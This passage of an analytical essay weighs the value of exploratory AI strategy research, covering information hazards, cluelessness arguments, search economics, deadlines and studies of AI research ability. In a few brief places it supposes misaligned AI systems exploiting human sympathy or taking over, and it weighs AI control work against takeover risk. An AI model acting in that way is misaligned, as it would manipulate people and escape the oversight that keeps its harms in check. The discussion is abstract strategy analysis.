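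Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. *Types of information hazards*, an EA Forum list of Bostrom's definitions, gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example of a data hazard. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without the details, and an attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea increases the risk, even if people already know it.

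Strategy researchers are more likely to create idea and attention hazards than data hazards. An essay explaining how a small group could use AI to seize power might give somebody the idea, and a widely read warning about a powerful technology might attract people who want to build it.

The formula for discovery value leaves out these harms because it includes only the funder's own choices. The search for Programme C was worth 30 units before its cost. Suppose it also has a 0.1 chance of revealing a dangerous method, which the funder would never use. If it does reveal the method and the researchers publish everything, there is a 0.2 chance that somebody will use it and do 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 40 units, so the search is worth 30 − 40 = −10 units before its cost. If the researchers can keep the method secret, the search is still worth 30.

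Secrecy means fewer people can check the work, so a false alarm is more likely to go unnoticed. It may also fail. If ten groups find the method independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. One group's decision to publish may therefore do less harm than it seems, because another group might have published soon anyway.

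### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

These examples use made-up probabilities for harms that the funder can describe. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody can justify such probabilities when all the consequences count. His argument is about impartial altruism, which means trying to do what is best for everyone an action could affect, however distant in space or time. A later summary by DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises:

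- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value. A rule of thumb isn't enough unless we have reason to think it tracks those consequences.
- If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect one action's value to be higher than the other's, lower or equal. Any precise figure would be arbitrary, and we shouldn't force ourselves to make a best guess.
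- Our understanding of the consequences really is that coarse, whichever two actions we compare.

So nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni doesn't recommend inaction, because its consequences are just as hard to foresee. People can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

The third premise bears most directly on exploratory research. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that misaligned AI systems could exploit the sympathy the campaign creates. Should they now expect the considerations they haven't thought of to be worse as well, and by how much? DiGiovanni argues that the answer depends on how people notice considerations, which nobody understands well. A bias towards action may make people notice reasons to intervene, while their interests and chance conversations may draw their attention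 elsewhere. The Good–Turing method can at best estimate the chance that the next consideration will be new, not which side it will favour.

Even the possibilities people have thought of are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI leaves humans nothing and one in which it leaves them 1 per cent of the reachable universe. People can divide such categories, but there are soon too many cases for anyone to assess.

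DiGiovanni represents this vagueness with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability distributions instead of one. For example, one distribution might give those two versions of an AI takeover weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while another reverses them. By the maximality rule, one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

He applies it to AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. In his example, this work could reduce the chance of a permanent AI takeover by up to 2 percentage points, or increase it by up to 1, perhaps by making AI companies complacent. He says he made these numbers up, and argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

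### Research as preparation for later choices

If we can't tell which interventions are good, one option is to do more research and let better-informed people decide later. DiGiovanni calls this capacity-building. He distinguishes high-footprint forms, such as building a movement, from low-footprint forms, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. He thinks research may help our successors find or carry out interventions that are good by their own standards, but may also do harm in ways we can't weigh against this benefit.

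Discovery can make decisions worse by shifting attention. Someone who spends their free time investigating an intervention will have it in mind later, and may attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) quotes DiGiovanni's warning against treating our future selves "as perfectly coherent extensions of our current selves".

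DiGiovanni also argues that research may lack a clear advantage even if it leads to a reliably good choice. Suppose that without research, a successor will choose a programme worth 300 units under one distribution and minus 300 under another. With research, the successor will choose one worth 50 under both. Doing the research is 350 units better under the second distribution but 250 worse under the first, so the maximality rule gives no reason to do it.

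When Vinding defended research, DiGiovanni replied that his main objection was to its side effects, especially on events that could fix the course of the future. Suppose a round of search for C gains 20 units after its cost, but also shifts people's attention, which does either 200 units of good or 200 units of harm. If the chance of good could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the side effects average between −40 and +40 units. The project is then worth between −20 and +60, and the maximality rule doesn't recommend it. Eliminating the search's cost of 10 units would raise the range to between −10 and +70, and the rule still wouldn't recommend it. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, because a small, certain improvement doesn't settle which option is better.

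The result depends on the size of the side effects. If they were 50 units in either direction, the project would be worth between 10 and 30 units, and the rule would recommend it. A private study that informs one grant may have smaller side effects than a famous report, but DiGiovanni could reply that the grant itself has consequences nobody can foresee.

### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

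One reply is that because the funder doesn't know whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, it should treat them as cancelling out and count only the 20 units it can foresee. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which side is larger doesn't mean the two are exactly equal. Each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those still undiscovered, so even if they had seemed balanced before, they probably wouldn't afterwards.

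Robi Rahman responded that this would be good news, because we could correct our estimates in whichever direction the evidence pointed. DiGiovanni said the evidence points in several directions and it is unclear how to combine it, which is different from having no evidence.

In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a public question session, Robert Jones, posting for the AI model Claude, raised a case from the philosopher James Joyce. Somebody draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. We know nothing about the drawn coin's bias, but a probability of exactly one half for heads seems right. DiGiovanni agreed about the urn, but said that we can have general reasons to doubt that unknown considerations are symmetrical, even if we can't name an unmatched pair. The distinction is fair, because we know how the urn was filled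 but not how people come to notice considerations. It shows that a claim of perfect balance needs an argument, but not that every estimate other than zero is equally reasonable.

### Whether past success carries over

Another reply appeals to history. Someone in 1800 who promoted peace, reflection and better institutions would probably have done good over the next two centuries without foreseeing most of what happened, and research may be a similarly reliable strategy. DiGiovanni accepts that past success is some evidence, but doubts that it carries over to outcomes on a cosmic scale, which may depend on different mechanisms, such as how civilisations settle space. He thinks the other evidence is so hard to weigh that a little evidence from history can't settle the comparison, just as eliminating the cost of the search couldn't.

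Discoveries have also caused harm that nobody foresaw. A participant in the *AMA*, mal_graham, suggested gunpowder as an example, since the alchemists who developed it were looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. Somebody else would probably have discovered gunpowder eventually, so only the harm from having it earlier counts against their discovery.

DiGiovanni draws a more pessimistic lesson from the history of effective altruism, in which people have repeatedly found considerations that made seemingly good interventions look bad. For example, persuading people to eat less beef may lead them to eat more animals, because they switch to smaller ones. Ben West replied in the *AMA* that many supposed surprises were risks people already knew about but had misjudged. West had heard of the problem with beef early on, and remembered somebody saying in 2015 that MIRI,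 an organisation working on AI risk, did more harm than good by drawing attention to advanced AI. West also thought that recent discussions mostly refined those of 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people had been only vaguely aware of such risks, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't seen specifically how harm could happen.

This disagreement affects what to fund. If the main problem is that people misjudge known risks, more research on those risks would help. If people keep missing important considerations, they need exploratory research, but they also have more reason to fear that its next finding will leave out something important. The apparent shortage of new insights that Daniel and OscarD discussed therefore weakens both the case for exploration and DiGiovanni's pessimism.

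A more modest defence is that, even if we can't show discovery to be good overall, it is still prudent to pursue because no other process has ever changed what people are unaware of, and it may eventually reveal which interventions help. But research may also convince people that they have found such an intervention when they haven't. Although the defence gives a reason to prefer inquiry to deliberate ignorance, it doesn't show that real insights will outweigh false ones.

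### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026 the EA Forum published the results of a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this isn't a neutral verdict on his argument, but the judges' comments on the best essays are useful.

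Vinding's essay, which shared second place, rejects the maximality rule because one dissenting distribution can block a preference that all the others support. In its place, Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. For an option whose value ranges from below zero to above it, a simple measure is:

Degree of betterness = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

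For the search worth between −20 and +60 units, this is 40/80 = 0.5, so the funder has some reason to go ahead. Eliminating the search's cost raises the figure to 0.75, whereas it made no difference under the maximality rule. Vinding expects research, including research that looks for new interventions, to do well by such a standard. A discovery that reverses the case for a specific intervention can mean that the intervention is harmful, but making such discoveries is part of the purpose of research. Vinding also finds fewer past discoveries that count against research than against specific large-scale interventions.

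DiGiovanni replied that the ends of the range may be too vague to support even a graded comparison. This is a serious problem for the funder. If the chance that the side effects do good ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 0.4 to 0.6, the project is worth between −60 and +20 units, and the degree of betterness falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Vinding's measure makes better use of a range than the maximality rule does, but it doesn't determine which range the funder should use.

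Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that someone with imprecise probabilities can still rule out some options. Suppose Project X is worth 100 units under one distribution and −20 under another, Project Y is worth the reverse, and a cautious Project Z is worth 10 under both. Tossing a coin between X and Y is worth 40 units on average under either distribution, so a funder can reject Z. A small benefit under every distribution is therefore not enough to justify a research project. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judge Jesse Clifton found the argument neat but gave little weight to the options it doesn't rule out, because an option that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another.

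dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, an entry written entirely by the AI model Claude Fable 5, compares exploring with never exploring. Staying in a familiar field yields 1 unit per period. An unfamiliar field has a chance p of yielding 2 units per period, and otherwise costs 50 units on first contact, after which the explorer retreats. Over T periods, exploring gains T units if the field is good and loses 51 if it is bad, counting the period wasted. It is therefore worthwhile when p is above 51/(T + 51).

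| Number of periods | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

If p could be anything from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring is better over 500 periods throughout the range, so it is the right choice even under the maximality rule. But DiGiovanni points out in his reply to the essay that nobody knows how many periods there will be. With p at 0.15, exploring gains about 32 units over 500 periods but loses about 28 over 100. He also objects that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether an action does good. In the model, one visit reveals everything about the unfamiliar field, whereas the funder would have chosen the wrong programme after a search that found only the lost researchers.

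The same essay simulates decisions with and without feedback. With feedback, an explorer that picked at random among options it couldn't rank did about as well as one with precise probabilities, because both learned from the results. Without feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. AI strategy research is often closer to the case without feedback, although the funder may still see intermediate signs of whether a programme is working.

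In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, Kokko (2026) proposes ignoring consequences that we can't assess, since they can't give us usable reasons, and treats research as a bet that we can learn to assess more of them. DiGiovanni had already objected to similar proposals, arguing that people can divide up the consequences in different ways and that each division may favour a different action. Kokko answers that we should include every consequence we can reasonably estimate and leave out only the rest. But even if a funder can foresee that a project will produce new ideas, those ideas are valuable only if they improve a later choice, and the consequences of that choice may be among those Kokko would ignore.

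In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks DiGiovanni where justified comparisons between actions end. Most people would refuse to press a button certain to cause human extinction, and would stop a hostile superintelligence from attempting to cause it. Side effects become harder to weigh as the examples become more realistic, but Buhler sees no obvious reason why comparisons must be unjustified in every real choice. DiGiovanni allows that people with much better evidence could compare some actions, so Buhler's argument doesn't refute DiGiovanni's. But it does suggest looking for the research projects that are easiest to justify, such as those that inform a single decision and have few other effects.

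### If the probabilities are precise

Many readers will reject imprecise probabilities. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, discusses the orthodox alternative of giving precise estimates for all the long-term effects and choosing the action with the highest expected value. On this view, even a fragile estimate (one with little "resilience", in Askell's term) can guide a choice. Lewis holds that people make better decisions this way. DiGiovanni replies that no one can test which decisions are better without already assuming a precise distribution over the problems people will face.

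A funder who agrees with Lewis avoids the conclusion that research has no determinate value, but still has to count the research's side effects. In the earlier example, the search gained 20 units and had side effects of either plus 200 or minus 200. If these are equally likely to be good or bad, the project is worth 20 units. If the chance that they are good is 0.45, the project is worth nothing, and at 0.4 it is worth −20. Leaving out the side effects treats their average as exactly zero, and a small error in that estimate can reverse the decision.

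The funder should also correct for bias in which considerations people notice. Suppose researchers have found six considerations in favour of a programme and three against, all equally important. If they are twice as likely to notice a favourable one, the full set is probably balanced. A precise probability based on the raw count would be wrong, and careful calculation would not fix it.

The range that prevented a verdict under the maximality rule can be a reason for further study. Suppose the chance that the side effects are good is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. A funder who could learn which chance is correct before starting would cancel the search in the first case and gain 60 units in the second. That averages 30 units instead of 20, so the information is worth 10. If the side effects were only plus or minus 50, the information would be worth nothing, because the search would be worthwhile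 either way. To estimate the side effects of a new report, the funder could start by finding out what people did differently after reading earlier ones, including readers outside the intended audience.

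## Deadlines and leaving the search to later AI systems

A funder who can search for Programme C for as long as it takes can expect to gain 200 units. But decisions about AI may have to be made before the search is finished. For example, a programme that would help while governments are writing AI rules may be useless once they have finished. On the other hand, later AI systems may be able to do the search more cheaply, which would be a reason to put it off.

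### How the time left changes the value of search

In the basic example, a round costs 10 units and has a 0.1 chance of finding C, which is worth 300 units more than Programme A. If there is time for n rounds and the funder stops once it finds C, then:

Expected net gain = 20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 200 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Rounds available | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 82 |
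| 10 | 130 |
| 20 | 176 |
| No limit | 200 |

Early rounds add the most because the funder is less likely to need the later ones. For the same reason, uncertainty about the deadline lowers the value of searching. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of disappearing after each round, the funder has time for ten rounds on average, but the search is worth about 105 units instead of 130.

A deadline matters much less if C may not exist. The funder who earlier gave C a 0.5 chance of existing planned to give up after eight empty rounds anyway. For that funder, a limit of five rounds reduces the value of the option to search by 5 units, from 64 to 59. A funder who is sure that C exists loses 118 units under the same limit.

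The funder can also compensate for a short deadline by running several searches at once. If there is time for only one round, five teams working in parallel would cost 50 units in total and have a 0.41 chance that at least one finds C, for a net gain of about 73. The best number of teams is eleven, which raises the net gain to about 96. These figures assume that the teams' chances are independent, so teams with similar training would do worse.

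So far, we have assumed that the funder can use C as soon as it is found. In practice, somebody has to design the programme, hire people and persuade others to cooperate. If the deadline is twenty rounds away and setting up C takes fifteen, only a discovery in the first five rounds is useful, and the search is worth 82 units instead of 176. A funder who already had staff ready to run a new programme might cut the set-up time to ten rounds, which would raise the value of the same search to 130 units.

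A discovery may also be worth less the later it comes. Suppose ten years remain, each round of search takes a year, and C yields 40 units a year to A's 10. Finding C in the first year leaves nine years of gaining an extra 30 units, or 270 in total. Finding it in the sixth leaves four years and a gain of 120. If each search has a 0.1 chance of success and costs 10 units, the sixth has an expected gain of 12, but the seventh has an expected gain of only 9. The funder should therefore stop after six years even if C hasn't been found, and this plan is worth about 49 units.

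### Ord's argument about timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) considers when people should do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He argues that we are nearsighted about the future. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was greater, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later tools might also have made the same work easier. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more when the danger is closer.

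But other things are often not equal. Ord's main exception for our purposes is course setting, or changing the direction of later work. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it gains more from noticing this in its second year than in its twentieth. Early work can also build lasting skills or bring in more people. Ord thinks an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

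His last reason for starting early is that some research has to happen in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra teams can't fully replace extra years. He is least certain of this reason, because the business examples he knows of suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord finds it quite plausible that research on a specific risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much now as later. These figures are guesses, but exploratory strategy research is mostly work on direction, so his argument favours doing it early.

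However, exploratory researchers are also nearsighted and may be less likely to find the right programme when the danger is far away. Suppose the first search in the ten-year example has only a 0.05 chance of finding C. Its expected gain is 0.05 × 270 = 13.5 units, compared with 12 for a search in the sixth year with a 0.1 chance. The early search is slightly more valuable, even though it is half as likely to succeed, because finding C earlier improves more years.

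When Ord wrote in 2014, surveyed experts typically gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, though leading researchers typically said 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. If progress is anywhere near that fast, new discoveries will have fewer years to be useful. We can also see the problems more clearly now that they are closer. By Ord's reasoning, both changes make the case for direct work stronger than it was in 2014.

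### When waiting pays

Suppose later AI systems reduce the cost of a round from 10 units to 1. Finding C still takes ten rounds on average, so an unlimited search gains 300 − 10 = 290 units instead of 200. But C may no longer be usable by then. If p is the chance that it is, the funder should wait only if:

290p > 200, so p > 0.69

That condition is hard to meet, because capable systems have to arrive in time, the funder has to get access to them, somebody has to recognise that their answer is right, and enough time has to remain to act on it. If each of these has an independent 0.9 chance, p is only about 0.66 and the funder should search now.

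Even much better AI systems would barely change the break-even value of p. A search that found C immediately and without using any resources would gain 300 units, so p would still have to exceed two thirds. Faster systems could raise p itself by finding C sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily shorten the time that governments and companies need to act.

The case for waiting is stronger when the search is less promising. Let g be the expected gain from the next round before its cost. The funder can do that round now, or leave it to AI systems that may come too late, and in either case can leave any further rounds to them. Doing it now is better if:

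g − 10 > p × (g − 1)

When C certainly exists, g is 30 in every round, so the break-even chance is always 69 per cent. When C has only a 0.5 chance of existing, each empty round lowers g:

| Empty rounds so far | Expected gain from the next round | Wait if the chance that C stays usable is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 69% |
| 2 | 23.4 | 60% |
| 4 | 17.4 | 45% |
| 6 | 12.5 | 21% |

If p is 0.5, the funder should do four rounds now and, if they find nothing, leave the rest to later AI systems. Cheap search is most useful for the long stretch when success is doubtful and people would otherwise be close to giving up.

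### What AI systems can do so far

AI systems have become extremely good at solving problems that people have already posed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in the last few months. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

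In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examine the results OpenAI released in October for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to one model. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

These proofs can require new ideas, so AI systems do make some discoveries. But mathematicians had already stated the problems and agreed that they mattered, and they can check a proof line by line. A strategy researcher looking for missing considerations starts without a stated problem and often has no way to check the answer.

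Choosing experiments is a step closer to exploratory research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It matched the best expert attempt's score in less than half the computing time, and each run cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

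That is a bigger saving than the tenfold one in the funder's example, but every task had a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. Jaffe and Sherburn also say the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

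Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. None contained a component entirely new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that the models can't invent. The tasks may have rewarded skilful combinations of known methods, in which case we can learn little from them about whether models or human experts would be better at finding something new.

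OpenAI's reports describe a similar division of labour inside a company. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. It published a sequel in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate.

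The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI systems are beginning to contribute ideas as well as labour, although it comes from interviews at a company that sells such systems.

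Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on clear research questions with no clear route to an answer. They gave the agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly abandoned these after testing them on poor data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left over half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

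Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The failures are still informative because they came more from poor judgement about which ideas to keep than from a lack of ideas.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by having models compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated agreement between people was 77 per cent. But experts can be wrong, and a model that correctly preferred an unfashionable proposal would score lower if the researchers had preferred the other one.

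If an AI system generates leads easily but has poor judgement, its leads may not be worth testing. In the earlier example, a test cost 20 units and one lead in five was worth 400, which is 300 more than A. Testing a lead therefore gained 0.2 × 300 − 20 = 40 units over keeping A. If only one AI-generated lead in twenty is that good, testing a lead gains 0.05 × 300 − 20 = −5 units, so the funder shouldn't test such leads even if generating them is free. Testing breaks even when one lead in fifteen is good. An AI system could help by producing better leads or making tests cheaper, but not by producing more leads of the same quality.

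These studies all concern AI research, where an experiment can often settle a disagreement, so they probably overstate how well the same systems would do at strategy. They may also go out of date quickly. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every fifteen months, and nobody knows which trend the ability to find new questions will follow.

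### Which questions can wait

80,000 Hours recommends that most people work on known AI threats while some study more speculative questions now, rather than waiting for better information and better AI tools. It argues that nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent or how long there will be to act on each. Some of today's priorities may turn out not to matter, and a risk that seems speculative now could arrive suddenly. It also thinks it would be unwise to count on automating this research soon, because AI abilities are so uneven.

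In the funder's terms, this reply is mainly a reason to doubt that p is above 0.69. It doesn't show what share of the portfolio should go to strategy research, and it gets weaker as AI systems improve. Part of it would still hold even then, because judging how long a question can wait requires strategy research into which decisions are coming and when.

A more selective view is that people should work now only on questions they must settle before the handover, the point at which they can leave such research to AI systems. Forethought's essay *Which questions can't we punt* looks for such questions. This view fits the break-even calculation well when the question is already on the list. If the answer will be just as useful after the handover, p is close to 1, and the funder should save its money. The question of how to divide resources in distant galaxies might be able to wait, unless somebody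 is about to make a commitment that would be hard to reverse. But people need to know how to tell whether an AI system's strategic advice is trustworthy before they rely on it.

The rule is harder to apply to exploratory research, since nobody can say whether a consideration is urgent before thinking of it. The funder has to estimate what share of the search's possible findings would be useless by the handover. If later AI systems are certain to be available at 1 unit a round, searching now is better when that share is above 31 per cent. So a funder who believes that most undiscovered considerations could safely wait can still have good reason to look for them now.

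The funder can improve on this by directing the search towards decisions that people will make soon, such as what powers to give AI systems and who should control them. This narrower search might find fewer considerations, but more of them would be ones that could be used only now. It would also train people to judge strategic arguments. If the funder pays for no such research before the handover, AI systems may be able to produce many considerations quickly, but nobody the funder trusts may be able to tell which ones deserve attention.

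## Whether the value of discovery is systematically underestimated

A funder that lists only Programmes A and B will calculate that searching for Programme C is worth nothing. If the search has any real chance of finding something better, that figure is too low. Some people conclude that funders in general undervalue exploratory research. Their argument has three premises:

- Formal estimates put the value of discovery at zero.
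- Its true expected value is positive.
- No bias in the opposite direction makes up the difference.

Calculations with a fixed menu of options leave out the value of discovery, but search models like Weitzman's include it, and many funders decide without any formal calculation. A fixed menu can also overvalue ordinary research, since a study of option B is worth less to a funder who may find option C and no longer want B.

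It is easier to accept that discovery has a positive expected value, at least before costs and setting aside the harm that discoveries can do. But this weak claim doesn't show that a particular search is worth funding. A search that costs 10 units and might gain 300 is worth funding only if its chance of success is above one in thirty. If the chance is 0.1, a funder who values the search at zero and turns it down gives up 20 units on average. If the chance is 0.02, the funder has the wrong value but makes the right decision. The argument therefore needs evidence about how much people's lists of options and considerations leave out.

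### Options people leave out

In the early 1980s, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma asked students how to solve the shortage of parking on campus. The students had unlimited time and wrote down every idea they had. The researchers pooled the ideas, grouped variations together and asked other people to rate them. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, reports that the typical student had 11.2 ideas, of which only two or three scored above 45 on a scale where the best idea scored 100. The pooled list contained 25 ideas that good. The work was later published in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

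Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. In a second series of experiments, some students could earn up to a dollar for each good idea, and others earned 50 cents for every idea. Both groups still found only two or three good ones. When asked how many good ideas they had missed, students typically guessed about three, although the pooled list contained more than 20. Gettys suggests that the same failure of memory keeps people from thinking of an option and from noticing that it is missing.

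The number of missing ideas doesn't measure their value, because someone who already has an excellent idea gains little from 20 good ones. But we can estimate that value roughly from the ratings. Only 7 per cent of students thought of the best idea, improving the local trolley and transit systems. The second best, a multi-storey car park, scored 77.5. The student newspaper was publicising it heavily, and 63 per cent of students thought of it. No other idea scored above 60. If thinking of one of these two ideas didn't affect the chance of thinking of the other, seeing the full list would have improved a student's best idea by at least 27 points on average.

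Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied decisions that mattered to the participants personally. In the first of their five studies, people identified less than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they identified. If the missed alternatives also vary as much in quality, the person more likely than not missed the best one.

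Even then, the loss may be small. Suppose someone has thought of five options out of ten. If an option's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best of five is worth 83 on average and the best of ten is worth 91, so the other five options add only 8 points. The loss is larger if a few options are far better than the rest. For example, if the chance that an option is worth more than x is proportional to 1/x², doubling the list from five to ten raises the average value of the best option by about 40 per cent.

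AI strategy may resemble the second case. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay calling for more work in the field, suggests that the best AI interventions are more than 100 times as effective as the median one. This figure is its author's expectation, not a measurement. If it is right, one missing option could be worth more than everything on the list.

People also overlook considerations. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a list of 28. Among the 62 who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives, including 7.6 that they hadn't thought of on their own. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their own top five, and one in ten had missed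 their most important.

Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, so some of the 7.6 objectives may have mattered little. The top-five figure is harder to dismiss, because the students ranked those objectives themselves. But the value of discovering a consideration depends on whether it changes the decision, and we don't know how many students would have chosen a different school if they had thought of the missing objectives earlier.

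Another line of research suggests that people give too little weight to possibilities that aren't listed. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a breakdown into branches. When they removed some branches, people didn't add enough probability to the branch for all other causes. Bond and colleagues mention this "pruning bias" as one of many signs that people think about decisions too narrowly.

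A funder could make the same mistake with its catch-all. If the chance of finding C is really 0.1 but the funder puts it at 0.02, the search will seem to be worth 6 units instead of 30, and the funder won't pay 10 for it.

### From parking to AI strategy

Strategy researchers may be better than most students at thinking of options. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983), 12 psychology graduate students and 12 undergraduates suggested how a penniless Canadian student who wasn't allowed to work could live in Oklahoma. The graduate students had 213 ideas in total and the undergraduates 127. The best graduate student did nearly as well as the pooled list from an earlier study.

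Neither group had special knowledge of the problem, but on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the typical graduate scored 56 and the typical undergraduate 30. Engelmann and Gettys therefore think the difference came from the graduates' ability to generate varied ideas, though their sample was too small to rule out other explanations. Expertise alone may not help much, since car mechanics and curriculum advisers who had to list possible explanations in related experiments left out nearly as many as non-experts did.

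More basically, the experimenters could count only the options that someone in the study had thought of or that they had listed themselves. A student who missed the best parking idea could have found it by asking enough classmates. We can't learn from the experiments how many good options nobody thought of, and exploratory strategy research often looks for those.

Many of the missing options were also easy to find. Siebert and Keeney found that people created more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they saw category names or were warned that important items were missing and challenged to do better. So a funder who learns that its list is incomplete should probably begin with an afternoon of structured thinking.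 If that finds most of what is missing, a paid search has less left to find.

Working separately helps too. In one of the experiments Gettys describes, people saw which classes a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. On average, one person's list had a 0.34 chance of including the right subject. The chance was 0.43 for four people working together and 0.54 for the combined lists of four people working alone. In a field as small as AI strategy, where researchers constantly discuss one another's ideas, a funder might find more by asking a few people to work alone first than by paying for a larger group.

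### Giving up after bad luck

The experiments concern what people fail to think of, but people may also undervalue new options they have tried. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described one reason for this, which they called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

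Suppose a new programme yields 150 units in a good year and 50 in a bad one, with equal probability. Its average is 100, the same as Programme A's. Many funders try it for a year. Half of them have a bad year, conclude that the programme is worth 50 and go back to A. The other half have a good year, keep funding it and eventually learn from further results that it is worth 100. The average opinion is then 75, even though everyone recorded their results accurately, because the unlucky funders stopped before they had enough evidence to correct their estimates.

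Exploratory research is especially vulnerable to this effect because most projects find nothing. Suppose each project costs 10 units and has an independent 10 per cent chance of a discovery worth 300. The average net gain is 20 units per project, but a funder who pays for five has a 59 per cent chance of getting nothing. If the funders who get nothing quit, believing that each project loses 10 units, while the others continue long enough to learn the true average, the average estimate across all funders is only about 2 units per project. The bias could be even stronger in practice, because a funder can see immediately that a report is empty but may need years to see that a good idea was valuable.

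A funder avoids most of this bias by judging a type of research on more than its own results. If a funder has good reasons to put each project's chance of success at 0.1, five failures in a row are more likely than not, so seeing them should lower that estimate only a little. Stopping can still be the right decision, as it was after eight empty rounds for the funder who wasn't sure that C existed.

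Funders can also learn from one another. If they all shared their results, those who gave up early would see that others had done better. But if they mostly share successes, the average opinion could end up too high instead of too low. Denrell and March's model explains how a bias against new options can arise, but to know whether that bias affects AI strategy research, we would need to know how funders respond to projects that find nothing.

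### Why promising finds tend to disappoint

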